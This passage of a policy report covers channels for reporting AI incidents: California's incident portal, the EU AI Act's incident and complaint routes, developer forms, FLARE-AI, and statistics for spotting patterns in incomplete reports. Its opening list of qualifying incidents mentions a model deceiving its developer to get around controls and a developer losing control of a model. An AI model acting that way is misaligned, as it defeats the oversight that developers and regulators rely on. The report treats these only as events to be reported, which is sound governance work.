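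The portal is open to everyone but covers very little of what ordinary people experience. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
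- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A romance scam, a deepfake of a councillor or a sexualised picture from Grok would normally fall outside all four. The public is also unlikely to see a model deceive its developer, so the portal is probably most useful to researchers and people in the industry.

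SB 53 also requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's, so the state could leave every public report unread without breaking the law. New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same limit on subject matter applies there.

### The EU's incident reports and complaints

The EU's AI Act has separate routes for companies and the public. Companies report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives providers of "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest rules, up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and until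 it has told the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

These duties are not yet in effect. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

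User reports will matter under these rules because the deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A company that leaves complaints unread could argue that its 15 days have not begun. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how the duty should work, and the draft covers awareness. The final version could rule out that argument by treating a company as aware once it has received a sufficiently clear report.

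Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) objects that incident reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has to combine or publish them. The point about scattered reports is slightly overstated, since Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. The Commission could therefore combine all the reports, but it doesn't have to publish them.

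Since 2 August 2026, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act has been able to complain to the relevant authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, sets no deadline for an answer.

EU member states were slow to set up contact points for complaints about AI. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, but in April 2026 it listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those still awaited final approval. Germany has since made its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the central point for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency received more than 2,000 complaints under the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to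 its activity report, which is the nearest published guide to how many AI complaints it might receive.

The AI Office handles complaints about AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and about AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It has far more power than a user who reports a post to a platform. Under the amendments published by the Council of the EU, the Office can act on a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. It can order companies to preserve data and give access to their systems, and it must publish its final decisions on breaches.

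This route is harder to use than a platform's report button. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complainants must identify themselves and allege a breach of the AI Act, not just harm. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. With the high-risk rules also postponed, people can complain mainly about breaches of the Act's bans and transparency rules.

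One of those bans gives user reports unusual legal weight. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual deepfakes unless they have adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse". A company that ignores reports about its image generator therefore risks losing the right to offer it in the EU.

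### Reporting to the company that built the AI

Most people who have a bad experience with a chatbot will probably complain to its developer, if they complain to anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

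OpenAI had separate forms for reporting harmful content and security vulnerabilities. In the comparison, only the vulnerability form came with arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations and for public disclosure. Others may therefore learn of a flaw that a security researcher reports, but a user who reports a harmful answer has to rely on OpenAI alone.

Developers' forms also accept reports only about the developer's own systems. This works for someone who knows which chatbot gave the answer, but someone who gets a call from a cloned voice usually does not know whose software produced it, and so cannot tell which developer to report it to.

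McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies may prefer not to keep good records of harm because a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence in a lawsuit. He founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped companies would share incidents with it, but they have not done so on the scale he wanted. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which he calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes without the legal label of harm. A complaint can therefore improve a product without being counted as an incident.

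Companies would lose useful information if they relied on software instead of reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents were technical failures in production, and the people who reported them may have been engineers or business customers. The share could be quite different for harms such as manipulation, which may not register as a failure on a monitor.

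### Finding patterns in incomplete reports

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of the side effects detected by closer monitoring had gone unreported. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. An Australian hospital, by contrast, had filed reports for 71.6% of its patients with severe skin reactions, so reporting rates can vary widely from place to place.

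This makes it hard to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. Twenty reports would mean about 333 cases if people reported 6% of cases, but 1,000 if they reported 2%.

Regulators can still look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the product that name the harm, and *b* is the number that name something else. The numbers *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products.

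Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports about one chatbot, and 20 describe it encouraging self-harm. Of 1,000 reports about other chatbots, 50 describe the same thing. The ratio of the two proportions is 0.20/0.05, or 4. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 6.4. If the regulator had received only ten reports about the first chatbot, two of which described this harm, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 1.1 to 14.

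Severe under-reporting need not distort the ratio, because the ratio compares shares. If people report only 6% of all problems, each of the four numbers shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out. The ratio also stays the same if one chatbot's users report twice as readily as everyone else, provided they do so for every kind of problem. It becomes misleading when something changes how often people report one harm from one product. The table shows how far a few such changes would move the ratio in the example.

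| What changes | Reports about the chatbot that name the harm | Reports about other chatbots that name the harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 4 |
| The chatbot's users also file 300 complaints about slow answers | 20 of 400 | 50 of 1,000 | 1 |
| A campaign files 20 false reports of the harm | 40 of 120 | 50 of 1,000 | 6.7 |
| News coverage prompts 400 reports of the harm at a rival | 20 of 100 | 450 of 1,400 | 0.6 |

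Publicity alone could also create the pattern. If the chatbot were no worse than the others, five of its 100 reports would name self-harm. If a news story then made people five times as likely to report this harm from this chatbot, the regulator would receive 25 such reports out of 120, and the ratio would be about 4.2. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a product but doesn't prove that it causes harm.

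The method needs consistent names for products and harms, which AI reporting does not yet provide. A company can change a chatbot overnight without renaming it, whereas a drug sold under the same name keeps the same composition. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask for little more than the model's name, while developers said they also needed the version, how the person had accessed the model, and the person's location. Databases also classify harms differently. The ratio would be especially misleading for a database built from news stories, because it would partly measure which products journalists were writing about.

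### What carries over from platforms

AI incident reports share the main weakness of user reports on platforms. Someone who doesn't realise that a persona is synthetic won't report it to a platform or a regulator. Chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, but they may not recognise bad advice or manipulation, especially while it is influencing them.

A conversation with a chatbot is also private, so only the user can report it. But the same fault may affect many conversations. If it harms 1,000 people and each has a 1-in-500 chance of reporting it, at least one report is as likely as for a public post with 1,000 viewers who each have the same chance of reporting it. One report can be enough to get a public post removed, because the moderator sees the same post as everyone else. A report about a chatbot shows only one conversation, so somebody still has to work out that 999 others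 went wrong in the same way.

In this example, the regulator can expect two reports, which would hardly stand out among thousands of others. If the chance of reporting rose to 1 in 50, the regulator could expect 20, enough to show a pattern. Easier reporting may therefore help more with faults in chatbots than with popular posts, where the first report provides most of the benefit.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people report whenever they feel that something might have gone wrong with an AI system. The operator would pool these reports over time to evaluate the system. People reporting a problem would not have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which most could not do. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it, and a pool of loosely described complaints would be subject to all the biases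 in the table above.

A valid report also leads to a harder decision than whether to take down a post. The developer may have to retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw a feature, and any of these can affect millions of users who had no complaint. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for these changes than for removing one video, but the developer holds most of that evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the system and the tools the agent used. Users can save their own side of a conversation, but they can't see the hidden instructions the model received or which version answered them.

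A public agency has no advertising revenue to protect, so it has one less reason than a platform to ignore scams. But it still has to pay for every review, and it may have no more staff for this than a platform has. The FTC's portal for complaints about intimate images, for example, had led to no announced case against a platform by early December. McGregor adds that governments find it politically difficult to collect data that could make powerful companies liable for harm.

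### Sending reports to someone other than the developer

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for sending one report of an AI flaw to several recipients. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. People who answer yes to the last question receive guidance on where to go instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else fills in between six and about 30 fields, depending on their answers. They can keep the finished report to themselves or send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases in a format that software can read.

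This would make it harder for one company to bury a report, and people would not have to fill in a new form for each company when the same flaw affects several models. The designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. The designers have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up fixes. The experts came mainly from AI companies, universities, and safety and security bodies, so it is unclear how well the form would work for a scam victim. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people without technical knowledge report incidents.

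Sending reports to more recipients also multiplies the work. If ten organisations each spend 15 minutes on the same report, it takes two and a half hours of staff time. The small curl project received so many plausible reports that it had to stop accepting them for a month, and a form that reaches dozens of recipients at once could overload many of them in the same way. Longpre and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit collected reports of unfixed flaws.

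McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, where they have experience and companies object less. He points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security incidents may be the easiest way to get a public system running, but it would postpone help for people who report fake nudes or deepfake advertisements, since neither requires a security breach.

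### Deadlines and replies

The Michigan audit of X, in which copyright reports succeeded and nudity reports failed, provides some evidence that legal duties make platforms act on reports. But copyright law sets no fixed number of hours for removal, so the audit is better evidence for enforceable duties than for deadlines.

A badly designed deadline can do harm, as when Meta's system closed a report because nobody had read it within 48 hours. A deadline for AI incidents would have to require someone to read the report and make a decision. It should also allow more time to find the cause, which may take weeks. The EU already lets companies file an incomplete first report and add to it later.

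The AI Office has deadlines for responding to whistleblowers and national authorities, but the AI Act sets no comparable deadlines for ordinary complainants. Employees and others with professional ties to an AI company can use the Office's whistleblower tool anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they receive confirmation within seven working days, learn within 14 whether the Office can handle the case, and normally hear about follow-up within three months. When a national authority asks the Office to examine a company, the Office must answer within four months.

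The case for answering everyone who reports rests on interviews and surveys in which people described giving up on reporting because nothing seemed to happen. No experiment appears to have tested whether replies make people report more. Replying would take modest staff time at the volumes known so far. If each of 2,000 complaints a year took an hour to answer, the work would occupy little more than one full-time employee. Each reply would have to give the decision and a reason, not just thanks.

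### Test reports and random samples

Test reports have produced some of the best evidence about platforms, because the researchers knew beforehand which reports were valid. Researchers could test AI developers and regulators the same way, by collecting flaws they can reproduce, reporting them through the public form, and recording who replied and what changed. With 100 valid reports, they could estimate the share handled correctly to within about ten percentage points.

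The main objection is that testers would take reviewers' time and might delay real cases. A hundred reports a year would be a small burden for a large developer but a heavy one for a small agency. Testers could waste less of that time by reporting real flaws that nobody has fixed. Inventing incidents would be riskier, especially in reports to a government, which may treat a false statement as an offence. An agency could avoid that legal risk by authorising the tests itself without telling the staff who sort the reports.

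A regulator could also check a random sample of the reports a developer has rejected, as an auditor could for a platform. This would not reveal harms that nobody reported. To find those, someone would have to sample conversations directly.

Sampling conversations works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious harm, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. They would also read many private exchanges in which nothing had gone wrong, and people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Software could do the first reading, but it may miss the same harms as the developer's existing monitors.

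### Access to the logs

Investigators need logs to find out why an AI system did something. Ezell and colleagues recommend examining the system's activity, its design and the tools it could use. The AI Office's new powers to preserve data and demand access partly meet this need, at least for the companies it supervises. But a company may delete its logs before a complaint reaches the Office, so these powers are most useful if the Office acts early.

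Companies understandably object that logs can contain trade secrets and that a detailed record of harm could help people sue. McGregor proposes that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might encourage companies to look for faults, but it would also keep the best evidence from the people those faults had harmed.

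Privacy is the harder problem. Sidhu and colleagues point to research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data stripped of names. Someone who reports a conversation can agree to its release, but to learn whether the same fault harmed others, an investigator has to search the conversations of people who never complained. The developer could run that search itself and give the regulator only the totals, but the regulator would then depend on the developer's own count of its failures, as it does with a transparency report.
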